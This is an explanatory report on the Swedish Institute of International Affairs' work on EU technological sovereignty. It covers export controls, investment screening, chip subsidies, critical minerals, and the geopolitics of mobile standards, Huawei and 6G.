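# The Swedish Institute of International Affairs on EU technological sovereignty, economic security and digital governance

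## The institute, its researchers and the ideas they start from

The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI, from its Swedish name, Utrikespolitiska institutet) is a non-profit research institute in Stockholm, founded in 1938, that studies international relations and foreign policy. According to UI's own history, a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, allowed the plan for the institute to go ahead. UI's researchers write for academic journals and produce briefs and reports for officials and the general public.

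A small group of the institute's researchers works on Europe and technology. They study how the European Union should respond when other states use trade, investment or access to technology to pressure it, and how far Europe should try to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. They call the wider subject geoeconomics, which is states' use of economic means, such as trade or technology, to exert power over each other.

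Most of this work comes from UI's Europe Programme. The institute's page *Europe* divided the programme into three overlapping areas: European democracy, foreign and security policy, and "Europe in the geoeconomic era". The third covers the conditions under which the EU has to act geoeconomically and the tools it develops to do so. In April 2026 UI merged the programme with its sister programme on global politics and security. The new programme, *European and Global Politics*, lists the technological race, geoeconomics, climate change, migration and health among its subjects.

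An earlier project, which UI now keeps in *The Europe Programme Archive*, covered the geopolitics of technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together, as A4 does for paper and printers. Fägersten and Rühlig (2019), in *China’s standard power and its geopolitical implications for Europe*, argued that governments, above all China's, had started to treat standards as a strategic matter. Rühlig (2021), in *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards*, attributed this change to US-Chinese competition over key technologies, China's state-directed approach, and the often overlooked power of standards.

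The later project, which UI presents on its *Geoeconomics* page, widens the question to critical technologies. These are technologies on which security or economic power depends, such as semiconductors, AI and quantum computing. Björn Fägersten and the analyst Ulla Lovcalic run the project and study how and why different countries protect these technologies.

### The researchers

Fägersten is a political scientist with a doctorate from Lund University. A short CV from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs also lists a fellowship at Harvard, freelance consulting on political risk and a spell as an underwater warfare instructor in the Swedish Armed Forces. He was head of the Europe Programme and a senior research fellow when the 2019 brief on standards came out. By 2025 he was no longer head but was still a senior research fellow, and he was also chief executive of Politea, a geopolitical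 consultancy. He was lead researcher on *Controlling critical technology in an age of geoeconomics* (2023), which sets out the group's starting assumptions. He wrote it with three analysts in the programme, Lovcalic, Anna Lundborg Regnér and Swapnil Vashishtha.

Tim Rühlig is the specialist on China and standards. He joined UI as a research fellow in 2018 and, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Tim Rühlig* page, sat on the China task force of CEN and CENELEC, two of the bodies that write European standards. By 2025 he was senior analyst for global China at the EU Institute for Security Studies, an EU agency, and an associate research fellow at UI. For *The Race to Control Technical Standardisation*, which UI released jointly with the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China and the Swedish National China Centre, he surveyed and interviewed the chamber's members. Their answers give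 him a view of standard-setting that few outsiders get, but these firms have a commercial stake in the findings.

Mark Rhinard headed the Europe Programme from 2008 to 2015, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), but sources differ on his current role at UI. Stockholm University's *Mark Rhinard* page lists him as Professor of International Relations there and Research Director at UI, while UI's *Mark Rhinard* page lists him as a senior research fellow in the Europe Programme. The university's page seems more current, since it includes an article from 2026, while the books UI's page presents as his latest came out in 2016 and 2020.

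He studies how the EU copes with terrorism, pandemics, disasters and what he and his co-authors call creeping crises, which build up slowly and across borders while governments struggle to respond. He has written or edited books on the EU as a crisis manager and on cooperation in internal security. In a 2025 article, he and David Moloney examine how the European Commission's handling of the eurozone crisis shaped its influence during the Covid-19 pandemic. He has published little on technology. The closest items on the university's list are a 2021 chapter with Vashishtha, "Big Data as a Creeping Crisis", and several joint papers on how emergency managers use social media and deal with false information. None of the titles there concerns export controls, semiconductors, mobile networks or technical standards, so Fägersten, Rühlig and their co-authors have done most of the analysis of technology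 policy.

### Funding and review

UI does not take positions on policy, as it states on its page *About UI*. Its reports and briefs carry a notice that the views in them are the authors' alone, so a recommendation in a brief by Fägersten is Fägersten's and not the institute's.

In its notice in the 2023 report, UI states only that all manuscripts are reviewed. By 2025 it specified that at least two other experts in the field review each one. UI does not say in either notice whether the reviewers come from outside the institute or know who the author is, so the process may not be equivalent to the anonymous refereeing of an academic journal.

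About half of the institute's money comes from the Swedish government and the rest from various public sources and from publishing, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Swedish Institute of International Affairs* page. Individual studies have their own funders. The 2023 report received its funding from the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, which buys equipment for the armed forces, and the Association of Swedish Engineering Industries, which represents engineering companies. The Swedish Ministry of Foreign Affairs funded Fägersten's *Europe and the geopolitics of 6G* (2025) and also supported a second brief on the next generation of mobile networks, Rühlig and Van der Perre's *Technological evolution, looming geopolitics* (2025).

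These backers have interests in the subject. A defence buyer needs to know which technologies its allies will still sell it in ten years, and engineering companies must follow the export rules that governments write. Fägersten urges the EU to think of itself as a producer of network equipment, and Sweden is home to Ericsson, one of the world's main producers. None of this is evidence that a funder shaped a finding. Funding is more likely to affect which questions researchers take up, so a reader who knows who paid for the research can look for questions that the funders did not commission.

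### How dependence came to look like a weakness

Fägersten and colleagues start their argument at the end of the Cold War. Until then, Western governments had kept markets under export controls and heavy regulation. Afterwards they liberalised, and states and companies operated more separately. The authors argue that governments still expected markets to serve two political goals. They expected interdependence to keep the peace, because cooperation breeds more cooperation and because countries with close ties have more to lose from a war. They also expected countries that joined the world economy to eventually become liberal democracies. The report cites Haas, Keohane and Nye, scholars of integration and interdependence, for the first idea and Francis Fukuyama for the second.

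In this account, both bets failed with China. The country rose within the global economy but did not become a liberal democracy. After three decades of waiting, Western governments were less willing to accept practices such as state-sponsored corporate espionage and forced technology transfer, in which foreign companies must hand over know-how to do business in China. Economic ties between China and the West also failed to calm their rivalry, and each side came to see those ties as something the other could use against it.

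The evidence is better for the second failure than for the first. The United States and China have not gone to war, and someone who believes in the first bet could fairly call that a success. The report observes that neither government wants a military conflict, and gives this as one reason to expect a long conflict in the markets instead. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is arguably harder for the old view to explain, since Russia attacked despite its extensive trade with Europe, but the report mostly treats the war as a shock that pushed governments to bring manufacturing home.

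The authors do not think globalisation is over. They describe a market logic and a geopolitical logic that used to alternate in dominance. During the Cold War geopolitics came first and open markets operated where it left room. After 1990 this order was reversed. Now both logics are strong and operate in the same places. States pursue strategic aims through institutions meant to keep trade and payments moving, such as SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers, and the World Trade Organization's procedures for settling disputes.

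The authors argue that the rivalry centres on technology partly because China rose through industry and innovation more than through military force, so these are the fields in which it competes with the United States. China's 2015 strategy, "Made in China 2025", openly aimed at dominance in critical technologies. Another reason is that AI and quantum computing have both civilian and military uses, and progress in one field can unlock progress in another. Whoever develops them first may therefore gain a lead that is hard to close.

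In such a world, others can exploit a country's dependence. A state that controls a point through which other countries' data, money or components must pass can withhold access or threaten to. The report's most striking figure is that a single company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, supplied 90 percent of the advanced chips that major US technology firms used. The fear in that case was that a Chinese attack would stop production for everybody, which is a slightly different danger, since Taiwan was not threatening to cut anyone off. The report tends to treat disruption and coercion as one risk, though they are separate. A second supplier helps against disruption only if it is out of reach of the war, and against coercion only if it is out of reach of the hostile government.

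States have two reasons to build up and protect critical technologies: having them gives states power, and relying on others for them is riskier than for most goods. Some governments mainly want more power, some mainly want to be less vulnerable, and some want both. Their tools include export controls, investment screening and subsidies.

The authors also warn, too briefly, that the effects of these technologies on global security are hard to foresee. The technologies may even feed arms races and security dilemmas, in which one state's precautions look like threats to its neighbours, who then take precautions of their own. Trying to deny a rival these technologies can also backfire. Fägersten observed two years later that American limits on chip sales had given new momentum to China's old ambition of making its own. Such pressure gives the target a reason to escape it, so it may work less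 well the longer it lasts.

In his 2025 brief, Fägersten writes that Europe has critical dependencies on China for batteries, older types of chips and critical resources, and on the United States for cloud storage, generative AI and software. But American technology giants also depend on Europe, because they earn a good deal of their money over mobile networks that run on European equipment. Fägersten wants the EU to use that position as a counterweight.

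### Three terms and a hospital

Debates about EU technology policy rely on three terms that are easy to confuse. A hospital in an EU country that stores its patient records with an American cloud provider can illustrate them. Such arrangements are common. US companies lead the EU's cloud market, and the Government of Sweden's *A cloud policy for Sweden* describes Europe's reliance on suppliers from outside the EU as a matter of competitiveness, innovation and sovereignty.

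Economic security is protection against harm that other states can do through trade, investment, supply chains or access to technology. A foreign government could harm the hospital by ordering its provider to suspend the service or hand over the records. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), published by Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, raises the same concerns about continuity and confidentiality. It argues that the "sovereign cloud" products American providers are developing do not resolve them. Keeping an up-to-date copy of the records on a server in the basement would solve much of the continuity problem but would do nothing to keep the records confidential.

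Technological sovereignty is enough control over key technologies that no outside power can dictate how Europe uses them. A server in a hospital's basement does not provide that control. The hospital would need an alternative it could switch to, such as a European provider good enough to take over or software its own staff could run. Measures to create such alternatives differ from emergency planning. One option in *Tech Sovereignty*, from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), is to prefer EU-based providers in public procurement.

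Strategic autonomy is the EU's ability to make and carry out its own choices. Suppose a European hospital keeps its records with an American provider, and European ministers want to impose a tariff on American goods but hold back because they fear the hospital would lose access to those records. The EU has then lost some autonomy, even though nobody has cut off the service. The European Commission's "open" version of strategic autonomy keeps trade and cooperation with others, so the hospital could stay with its American provider as long as it was able to leave.

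One of these can exist without the others. A hospital with excellent backups is fairly safe from a cut-off but has almost no sovereignty. Europe could own every data centre on the continent and still lack autonomy if its 27 governments could not agree on what to do.

### Sweden and France

EU governments disagree about how much of this is worth paying for, and France and Sweden have traditionally held different views. Fägersten and colleagues name two internal forces behind the EU's new interest in protecting critical technologies. One is the French ambition for European technological autonomy, and the other is a wish to avoid repeating the fragmentation of the pandemic, when national interests sometimes came before solidarity. Sweden has a reputation for championing free trade inside the EU, and Fägersten and colleagues list a February 2021 Financial Times article about this in their bibliography.

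The difference is partly about what states are for. In the debate over the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission proposed in July 2025, France has leaned towards direct public support for industry, whereas Sweden thinks the state should provide good general conditions for companies. Each side has a reasonable worry about the other. Supporters of the French view can point out that a company choosing the cheapest supplier has no reason to consider the harm to others if that supplier is later used for blackmail. Supporters of the Swedish view can worry that "autonomy" will become an excuse for protecting favoured firms, which would harm customers and countries that depend on exports.

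Sweden has at least changed how it describes the problem. Its cloud policy treats foreign dependence as a strategic question, and in the *Statement of Government EU Policy* (2025) the Swedish government told parliament that Europe must take greater responsibility for its own security and competitiveness. This position is compatible with free trade and does not commit Sweden to any particular subsidy. Fägersten's own advice draws on both traditions. He wants a more competitive European market for advanced connectivity, as well as instruments to protect key industries from foreign control where necessary.

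## Export controls, investment screening and subsidies

A government that wants to keep control of a technology can use export controls to stop companies from selling it abroad, investment screening to stop foreigners from buying those companies, or subsidies to pay for more of the work to happen at home. Fägersten and colleagues compared how the United States and the EU used these instruments up to the spring of 2023. They concluded that the EU had moved furthest on funding and much less on common control, since national governments still made most decisions about exports and foreign takeovers.

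An imaginary Dutch company can illustrate how export controls, investment screening and subsidies work together. It makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers during chip production. A chipmaker in China wants to order some, and a Chinese state-owned fund offers to buy the company. The company also needs a new factory, which it could build in the Netherlands or the United States.

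### Export controls

An order from China may need an export licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which are products and software with both civilian and military uses. The government also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that suppliers may not freely sell to, and officials from five departments decide who goes on it. The government created the list in 1997 to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and has since added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group.

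American controls can also apply to a Dutch company. In 2020 the US government stopped sales to Huawei of any goods made with American technology, which covered almost every chip. In October 2022 it cut Chinese chipmakers off from the American equipment and services they needed to make high-end chips. Earlier administrations had aimed only to stay a few steps ahead of China, but Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted to "maintain as large a lead as possible" in the most important technologies.

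US export controls on chip-making equipment fail if China can buy the same machines from another country, and only the American supplier loses. The US government therefore needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most advanced equipment, and it reached a deal with them in January 2023. In March the Dutch trade minister announced controls on deep ultraviolet lithography systems, without mentioning the United States or China. Exporters of these systems would have to apply to the Dutch government for a licence.

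Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, sets common EU rules on dual-use exports. Its list of controlled items follows the decisions of international groups of exporting countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use technology. National authorities issue the licences, so officials in each of the 27 member states interpret the list for themselves.

A dispute over surveillance technology showed that some governments were reluctant to go beyond the international lists. European exports of this technology had contributed to human rights abuses, and the Commission proposed controlling them through a separate EU list. Nine governments, including Sweden's, objected in a joint paper that this would make European companies less competitive and depart from the practice of following the international groups. Eleven governments, including those of France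 and Germany, replied in another paper that the EU had to lead on human rights. The Czech Republic and Poland signed both papers, so the two sides were perhaps less united than they appeared.

The law omits the separate list. Article 5 instead requires a licence for unlisted surveillance products that are likely to be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters are expected to find out how the buyer will use the products, which leaves much of the checking to sellers, who have an incentive not to be thorough.

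Article 9 partly makes up for the missing list. It lets a member state control additional items on its own, for reasons of public security or human rights, and other member states can then act on its published list. If the Netherlands lists a machine and a German company makes a similar one, German authorities can require a licence by informing the company that the buyer may put the machine to a use of concern. National controls can spread this way without agreement among all 27 governments. But no government has to follow another's list, and Fägersten and colleagues warn that differing national measures could fragment the rules. For example, a Chinese buyer could switch from a Dutch supplier to a competitor in a country that has chosen not to act.

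Coordination seems to have advanced slowly since 2023. National Board of Trade Sweden's *De-risky business* (2026), a review by the Swedish government's trade agency, mentions only that the Commission suggested discussions about closer cooperation in 2024. Working with the United States has also become harder. Bruegel (2025), a think tank in Brussels, observed that the Trump administration had shown little interest in coordinating its China policy with allies. It had also threatened the EU with coercion, and Bruegel thought this threat remained despite a July 2025 trade deal that envisaged cooperation on economic security.

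### Investment screening

An investor who cannot buy the machines may still get the know-how by buying the company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews such deals. Until 2018 it could examine only investments that gave a foreign investor control. That year, after Chinese investment in American AI and robotics start-ups had reached record levels, Congress let it also review smaller stakes in companies that deal with critical technologies, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For new technologies, this power depended on a list from the Commerce Department, which by 2023 had identified very few of the technologies Congress had asked it to identify.

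The EU's first investment screening law, which has applied since October 2020, mainly gave governments a way to warn each other. A government that screens a deal must tell the Commission and the other member states who the buyer is, where the money comes from and which sector it concerns. The other member states can comment and the Commission can issue an opinion, but the country where the company is based decides. If a foreign buyer wanted a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, Germany could object that its own chip industry depends on them, but the Dutch government could still approve the sale.

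In the first reporting period, member states received 1,793 investments for review and found about 80 percent harmless or outside the rules. They blocked 2 percent of the rest, or roughly seven deals, including a bid by Shenzhen Investment Holdings for the Italian semiconductor company LPE. Fägersten and colleagues see the figures as confirmation that Europe remains open and that few investments are dangerous. But a low refusal rate is weak evidence of safety, because the most worrying buyers may avoid screening. Fägersten and colleagues themselves describe how two Chinese state-owned enterprises bought 75 percent of Alpi Aviation, an Italian drone maker, through an offshore company.

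More recently, the acquisition of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia raised security concerns only after the deal had gone through, according to the National Board of Trade Sweden. The crisis that followed caught governments and the Commission unprepared and disrupted supply chains.

Decisions on takeovers stayed national partly because of how the EU divides power. Trade policy belongs largely to the EU and national security to its member states, and blocking a takeover involves both. Twelve countries also had their own screening rules before the EU adopted its law in 2019. Cost is probably another reason, because a country that turns away a buyer loses the investment, while every country that uses the company's products shares the security benefit. This is an argument for joint decisions, but it also explains why a government would not want others to decide for it.

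The Commission has more power where the EU treats the problem as unfair competition. Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which took effect in July 2023, only the Commission investigates companies in the EU that receive money from foreign governments, and it can impose remedies if the money distorts the market. The Chinese fund could therefore pass Dutch screening and still face a Commission investigation.

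A new EU law on screening foreign investment will apply from 17 January 2028, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Every member state will have to screen investments in a minimum set of sensitive fields, including AI, dual-use goods and critical raw materials. The law also covers foreigners who invest through an EU subsidiary, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*, but each government still makes the final decision.

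The obligation to screen foreign investment will have a limited effect because most member states already did so. Only 18 of the 27 had screening regimes when Fägersten and colleagues wrote, but according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 26 had them before the new law and Cyprus was due to follow in April 2026. Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) accordingly predicts only an incremental effect on investors.

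Know-how can also leave Europe through outbound investment, for example when a European company funds a start-up in China. The Commission has recommended that member states review such investments in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies, but it has no power to stop them. Technology Industries of Sweden's *Discussion paper regarding outbound investments* (2026) argues that any law should cover only leaks of know-how that create concrete security risks, and should not serve the aims of industrial or trade policy. Technology Industries of Sweden is the engineering association that helped pay for the 2023 report, and its members would have to comply with such a law.

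### Subsidies

The Dutch company could consider the United States for its new factory. President Biden signed two spending laws there in August 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing, research and training, and provided another $24 billion in tax credits for chip production. The Inflation Reduction Act provided nearly $400 billion for clean energy through tax incentives, grants and loan guarantees. Some of its subsidies discriminated against foreign producers, and Europeans feared that investment would move to the United States.

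The European Chips Act's headline figure of €43 billion includes private investment, so it is not comparable to the American sum for semiconductors, which looks similar. The part of the act that helps bring new technology from the laboratory to industry has €6.2 billion in public funds, including €3.3 billion from the EU budget. The act's goal is to raise Europe's share of the world chip market from about 10 percent to 20 percent by 2030.

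National governments have to supply much of the remaining public money, but EU law restricts such aid because it can distort competition. They can get permission through an Important Project of Common European Interest, which normally requires at least four member states. The participating states pay for the project, and the Commission checks that the benefits reach the wider EU. The aid can support innovation up to its first industrial use, so it might help with a new kind of machine but not with a routine expansion. To get it, the Dutch company would need support from its own government and a project that at least three others wanted to join, whereas in the United States it would deal with one federal government.

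In *Governing Economic Security*, a 2026 analysis for SIEPS, Jarlebring counts 11 approved projects and concedes that they have had mixed success, partly because governments and large companies haggle over the terms. He also cites the EU's auditors, who found the EU far from its 20 percent target because reaching it depended largely on member states and private investors. Many of these have good commercial reasons to keep buying chips from abroad.

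### Deciding what to protect

Officials can use these instruments well only if they know which technologies and suppliers matter. The EU's 2023 Economic Security Strategy named four kinds of risk: weak supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, leaks of technology, and coercion by states that exploit economic ties. The Commission then listed ten critical technology areas to assess with member states. By September 2026 they had assessed semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. Companies had found it hard to provide the requested information without revealing trade secrets.

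The EU has made more progress in mapping imports, although the results depend heavily on the method. In 2021 the Commission screened more than 5,000 products and found that the EU depended on foreign suppliers for 390 of them, 137 of which it judged strategic. A 2026 study found 835 such dependencies and classed 378 as strategic. The new study used production data, where the Commission had used exports as a stand-in, and it set different thresholds, so the increase does not show that Europe became more dependent. Companies that want protection therefore have an interest in which method is used.

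In December 2025, the Commission followed up its strategy with a communication proposing that a dependency may count as high-risk if one country or operator controls at least 60 percent of EU supply, or if the supplying country has used such dependencies to coerce others before. The Commission also wants national economic security advisers, an information hub and a stronger role for the Economic Security Network, where it meets with member states. These would help governments share warnings about a Chinese fund seeking to buy a Dutch company, but the Dutch government would still decide whether to allow the purchase.

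### How the 2023 finding has held up

The claim that the EU has little common control still looks right in late 2026. The claim about funding is truer of the EU's plans than of its results. The proposed European Competitiveness Fund would have €234 billion for 2028–2034, and the Commission has proposed a second Chips Act, but the EU is far from on track to meet the first act's target.

Jarlebring's analysis helps explain this gap. In the past, EU market rules mostly solved what game theorists call coordination problems. Once everybody had agreed on a product standard, each country and company gained by following it. Economic security is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Member states are stronger if they resist American or Chinese pressure together, but any one of them may gain from a separate deal. While the Commission was negotiating a raw materials agreement with the United States, for example,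 the American side made offers to individual member states.

The Commission can use money to reward cooperation, but governments are more reluctant to give up control of money than of rules. A government can suspend or fail to comply with a common rule that turns out badly, but it cannot spend money it has paid into a common fund on a national alternative, and it pays before it sees any benefits. In the negotiations over the Competitiveness Fund, member states have already strengthened their influence over how the EU will spend it. The Commission has also repeatedly postponed its proposal for a tool to align national industrial policies.

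Jarlebring would put trade agreements and partnerships first and leave most large security investments to smaller groups of willing countries. The National Board of Trade puts more weight on continuous monitoring and shared intelligence. The Nexperia case supports the board's view, because it caught governments by surprise. But better information would have done little to settle the dispute over surveillance exports, because governments disagreed mainly about how to weigh human rights against competitiveness. Jarlebring similarly argues that risk assessments can narrow disagreements but cannot settle how much risk a country should accept.

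### The free-trade objection

Some critics worry that economic security policy will make Europe poorer and therefore weaker. Lost export orders reduce revenue for research, blocked takeovers can deprive companies of capital, and subsidies can keep weak firms alive. *Economic security, getting it right* (2024), by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, says that reducing risks can be sensible but that the main aim must be a stronger and more competitive economy. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Ten Priorities for the EU’s Economic Security Agenda* recommends that industrial policy focus on productivity rather than market intervention. Sweden and seven other member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, have argued that some EU supply chains are already highly resilient.

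The critics also have reason to worry about who advises the Commission. The National Board of Trade Sweden points out that less competitive firms may be the most eager to take part in risk assessments, because they hope for protection from foreign rivals. This danger probably grows as the Commission moves from broad questionnaires to talks with selected companies.

Defenders of the policy can reply that open markets protect a buyer only while there are other suppliers. If one supplier has undercut all the others, the market itself has created the dependence. Free traders can answer that trade agreements are a cheaper way to find new suppliers than subsidies, and the EU has recently made progress on agreements with India and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. This is a good answer for products that many countries make, but it is much less convincing for rare earth metals, where there are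 few alternatives to China in the short run.

### Critical minerals

*Critical Minerals* (Glemstedt and Reischl, 2026) summarises a panel that UI held in March 2026 on the raw materials needed for chips, batteries and weapons. It records the views of four researchers and an audience from industry, government and civil society, so it offers informed judgement more than new evidence. For these materials, the West is the target of export controls. China halted exports of rare earth metals to the United States in 2025 and could do the same to Europe. Deposits worth mining are uncommon, although the metals themselves are not especially rare, and China produces them more cheaply than anyone else.

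The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 sets goals for 2030. The EU should mine at least 10 percent of the strategic raw materials it consumes, process 40 percent and obtain 25 percent from recycling. It should get no more than 65 percent of any such material from a single non-EU country.

The panel gave good reasons to doubt that recycling can help much soon. The roughly 2,000 electric cars that Europeans bought in 2010 are now nearing the end of their lives. Europeans now buy two to three million a year, so if the batteries are of similar size, the old cars can supply only about a thousandth of the lithium that the new ones need. European lithium also often costs more to produce than lithium from elsewhere, and new mines face difficulties with permits, access to capital and local opposition.

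New technology can reduce the need for a particular mineral. Batteries now contain about 0.1 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour of storage, half as much as before, partly because many manufacturers have switched to lithium iron phosphate batteries. Total cobalt use has still grown because the world makes many more batteries. China leads in lithium iron phosphate technology, so a European carmaker that switches to it may become dependent on China for the technology instead of depending on cobalt.

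Glemstedt and Reischl expect Europe to remain dependent on imports in important parts of these supply chains. They conclude that strategic autonomy in minerals should mean reducing risk rather than becoming self-sufficient. Even reducing risk will be expensive, and the panel did not settle whether the EU, its member states or private companies should bear the financial risk of new mines and refineries.

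## Mobile networks, technical standards and 6G

Europe depends on other countries for critical minerals, many of its chips and much of its cloud storage, but it sells mobile networks to the rest of the world. Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Huawei of China lead the market for radio access networks (RANs), the antennas and base stations that connect phones and other devices to a mobile network. The United States has no comparable company and has shut out Huawei, so it relies heavily on the two Nordic firms. UI's researchers therefore see telecoms as the field where Europe has the most bargaining power.

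The same companies have led for years. In *What to Make of the Huawei Debate?*, Rühlig and Björk (2020) put Huawei's share of the mobile infrastructure market in 2017 at 28 percent, Ericsson's at 27 percent and Nokia's at 23 percent. ZTE, another Chinese company, had 13 percent and Samsung of South Korea only 3 percent. In 2025 Fägersten still described Samsung as trying to catch up.

### How a mobile standard is made

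A phone from Lisbon works in Seoul because the makers of phones and base stations follow the same technical standard. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, first describes what a new generation of networks should be able to do and sets a timetable. It did this for 6G in November 2023. Companies and research institutes then bring technical proposals to 3GPP, the main international body for mobile standards. Their engineers negotiate until they reach consensus, and 3GPP publishes the results in numbered releases. Release 21 will be the first to count as 6G.

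A company that invents a better way for many phones to share one frequency can patent the method and propose it to 3GPP. If 3GPP adopts it, everyone who makes compatible equipment has to use it, and the patent becomes "standard-essential". The company must then license the patent to anyone who wants it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but it can charge royalties. Competitors whose methods lost have to pay these royalties and may also have to redesign their products.

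Rühlig argues that standards bring political influence as well as income. His clearest example is a country that builds its railways to another country's national standards. Only suppliers from that other country can maintain and extend the lines, so the buyer will be more hesitant to oppose the supplier country's government. The example fits mobile networks less well because several companies build to the same global standard. A mobile operator can still become locked in, but mainly to the equipment it has already installed.

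China has gained influence in this process. When Rühlig wrote in 2021, Chinese companies held about a quarter of the votes in 3GPP's general assembly, while all European companies together held about a third. Chinese companies had also declared around a third of the standard-essential patents for 5G, up from about 7 percent for 4G. These counts are rough, since companies declare their own patents. Rühlig and Björk cite one count that put China ahead in 5G and another that put Europeans slightly ahead. The Chinese state sets targets for state-owned companies to take part in standard-setting, which has sometimes led to poor proposals.

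Rühlig worries most that engineers will start to judge proposals by nationality instead of choosing the best solution. He advises Europe to defend the system in which industry sets standards, and to let China gain influence inside it as long as China follows the rules. He also wants Europe to prepare for a split into rival institutions by spending more on research and making it easier to bring new technology to market.

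### What Europe won with GSM

Fägersten traces much of European companies' position in mobile networks to early agreement on common standards. The Nordic countries shared a first-generation analogue system, NMT. Europe then united behind GSM, the first digital system, which much of the world later adopted. A divided American industry lost influence over network equipment when the third generation arrived. In the fourth generation, South Korea moved early with WiMAX, which the American chipmaker Intel backed, but most of the world chose the rival standard, LTE.

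However, American firms returned with smartphones, above all the iPhone in 2007, and by the 4G era their search, content and cloud businesses, rather than Europe's equipment makers, captured most of the value that mobile connections created. Europe could repeat its success with 6G equipment and still earn little from what people do over the network.

GSM is also an imperfect model because the early contests were mostly commercial, whereas governments now ask whether a supplier's home country might spy on a network or shut it down.

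### Huawei and the 5G toolbox

The first Trump administration pressed US allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Rühlig and Björk accepted that Huawei could hardly refuse an order from the Chinese Communist Party, but doubted that a ban was the best answer. They argued that China spies mainly through applications and phishing, and could attack a network no matter who had built it. They thought encryption would protect better than a ban against espionage, as would spare capacity and a mix of suppliers against sabotage. In their view, the real purpose of a ban was to reduce Europe's dependence on China.

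A trusted supplier does not guarantee a secure network. *6G* (Holzapfel 2025) describes how hackers exploited weaknesses in Ericsson equipment in 2004–2005 to wiretap Greek officials. In late 2023, an attack on the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar left customers without service for several days. Operators also still exchange signals through SS7, a 1970s system that does little to check who is sending a message.

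But an untrusted supplier can still add to the danger. Rühlig and Van der Perre point out that network equipment needs regular maintenance from its maker, so a hostile government could do harm by ordering the maker to stop. Using several suppliers would reduce this risk in a way that encryption would not, but banning untrusted ones leaves Europe with essentially two makers of radio access network (RAN) equipment. Some countries had little variety to lose, however, as Belgium and the Czech Republic relied on Huawei for 80–90 percent of their mobile infrastructure.

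Rühlig and Björk proposed a policy they called "strategic access". Europe would buy from as many suppliers and countries as possible, and protect its own companies only where this failed. They also cited an estimate that replacing Huawei's base stations in Germany alone would cost €6.4 billion.

EU governments agreed in January 2020 on the 5G toolbox, a set of measures to limit security risks in 5G networks, including risks from suppliers. Each government decides how to apply it, and the results differ widely. By 2025, according to Rühlig and Van der Perre, Sweden had banned Huawei and ZTE, while France and Italy had passed laws that made Chinese radio access network (RAN) equipment unattractive to buy. Germany still left Huawei a significant place in its market, and Hungary and Cyprus had not restricted Chinese RAN suppliers.

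### The attempt to make the rules binding

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act. In *The spotlight on suppliers*, Charalambous and Michael (2026) call it the natural next step after the toolbox. The proposal would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Companies with ties to such a country could then count as high-risk suppliers and lose access to essential infrastructure.

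The proposal gave mobile operators 36 months to remove high-risk equipment. EU governments wanted a more flexible deadline based on the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Spain asked for four years, while the European Parliament moved to cut the period to two, as El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September.

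Operators objected to the cost of forced removal. The chief executives of 17 European companies warned that it could take money they need to build 5G and 6G and could disrupt services, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, and the operators would pay for the replacements, so both have an interest in the argument. The argument is still serious, because many operators have yet to earn a good return on 5G.

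At the end of November the governments dropped the power to designate countries. They feared economic retaliation from China, according to Politico reporting cited in Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026). They kept the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment from individual companies, and Huawei could still face restrictions, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also reported. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thought that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

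The change may matter little for Huawei, which everyone already has in mind. It matters more for lesser-known suppliers, because officials will have to make a separate case against each one. It also suggests that China has leverage of its own, since governments that drop a security rule for fear of retaliation have lost some autonomy. In early December 2026, the toolbox was still voluntary and the new act was still a draft.

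### What 6G is likely to be

The ITU wants 6G to carry more data, respond faster and connect many more devices than 5G does. Its newer goals are closer integration with AI, coverage in remote areas, and sensing. A network with sensing could locate people and objects that carry no phone from how they affect its radio signals.

Rühlig and Van der Perre see no clear urgent need for 6G yet, although they note that earlier generations also proved their value only after launch. They expect a gradual transition and are sceptical about the very high frequencies that feature in many visions of 6G. Operators had little success with 25–40 gigahertz in 5G. The main candidate for extra capacity in cities is a lower band, from about 7 to 24 gigahertz, and the highest frequencies will probably serve only small areas with heavy demand.

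Political disputes may arise over particular inventions, such as the reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel that steers radio signals around obstacles. Both the ITU's text and a document from China's 6G promotion group name it as a potential 6G technology. Ericsson and others promote repeaters, which pick up a signal and send it on. The standard could allow both by describing components that improve coverage without specifying what they are. No such compromise is possible for the radio signals themselves, because every phone and base station has to use the same ones.

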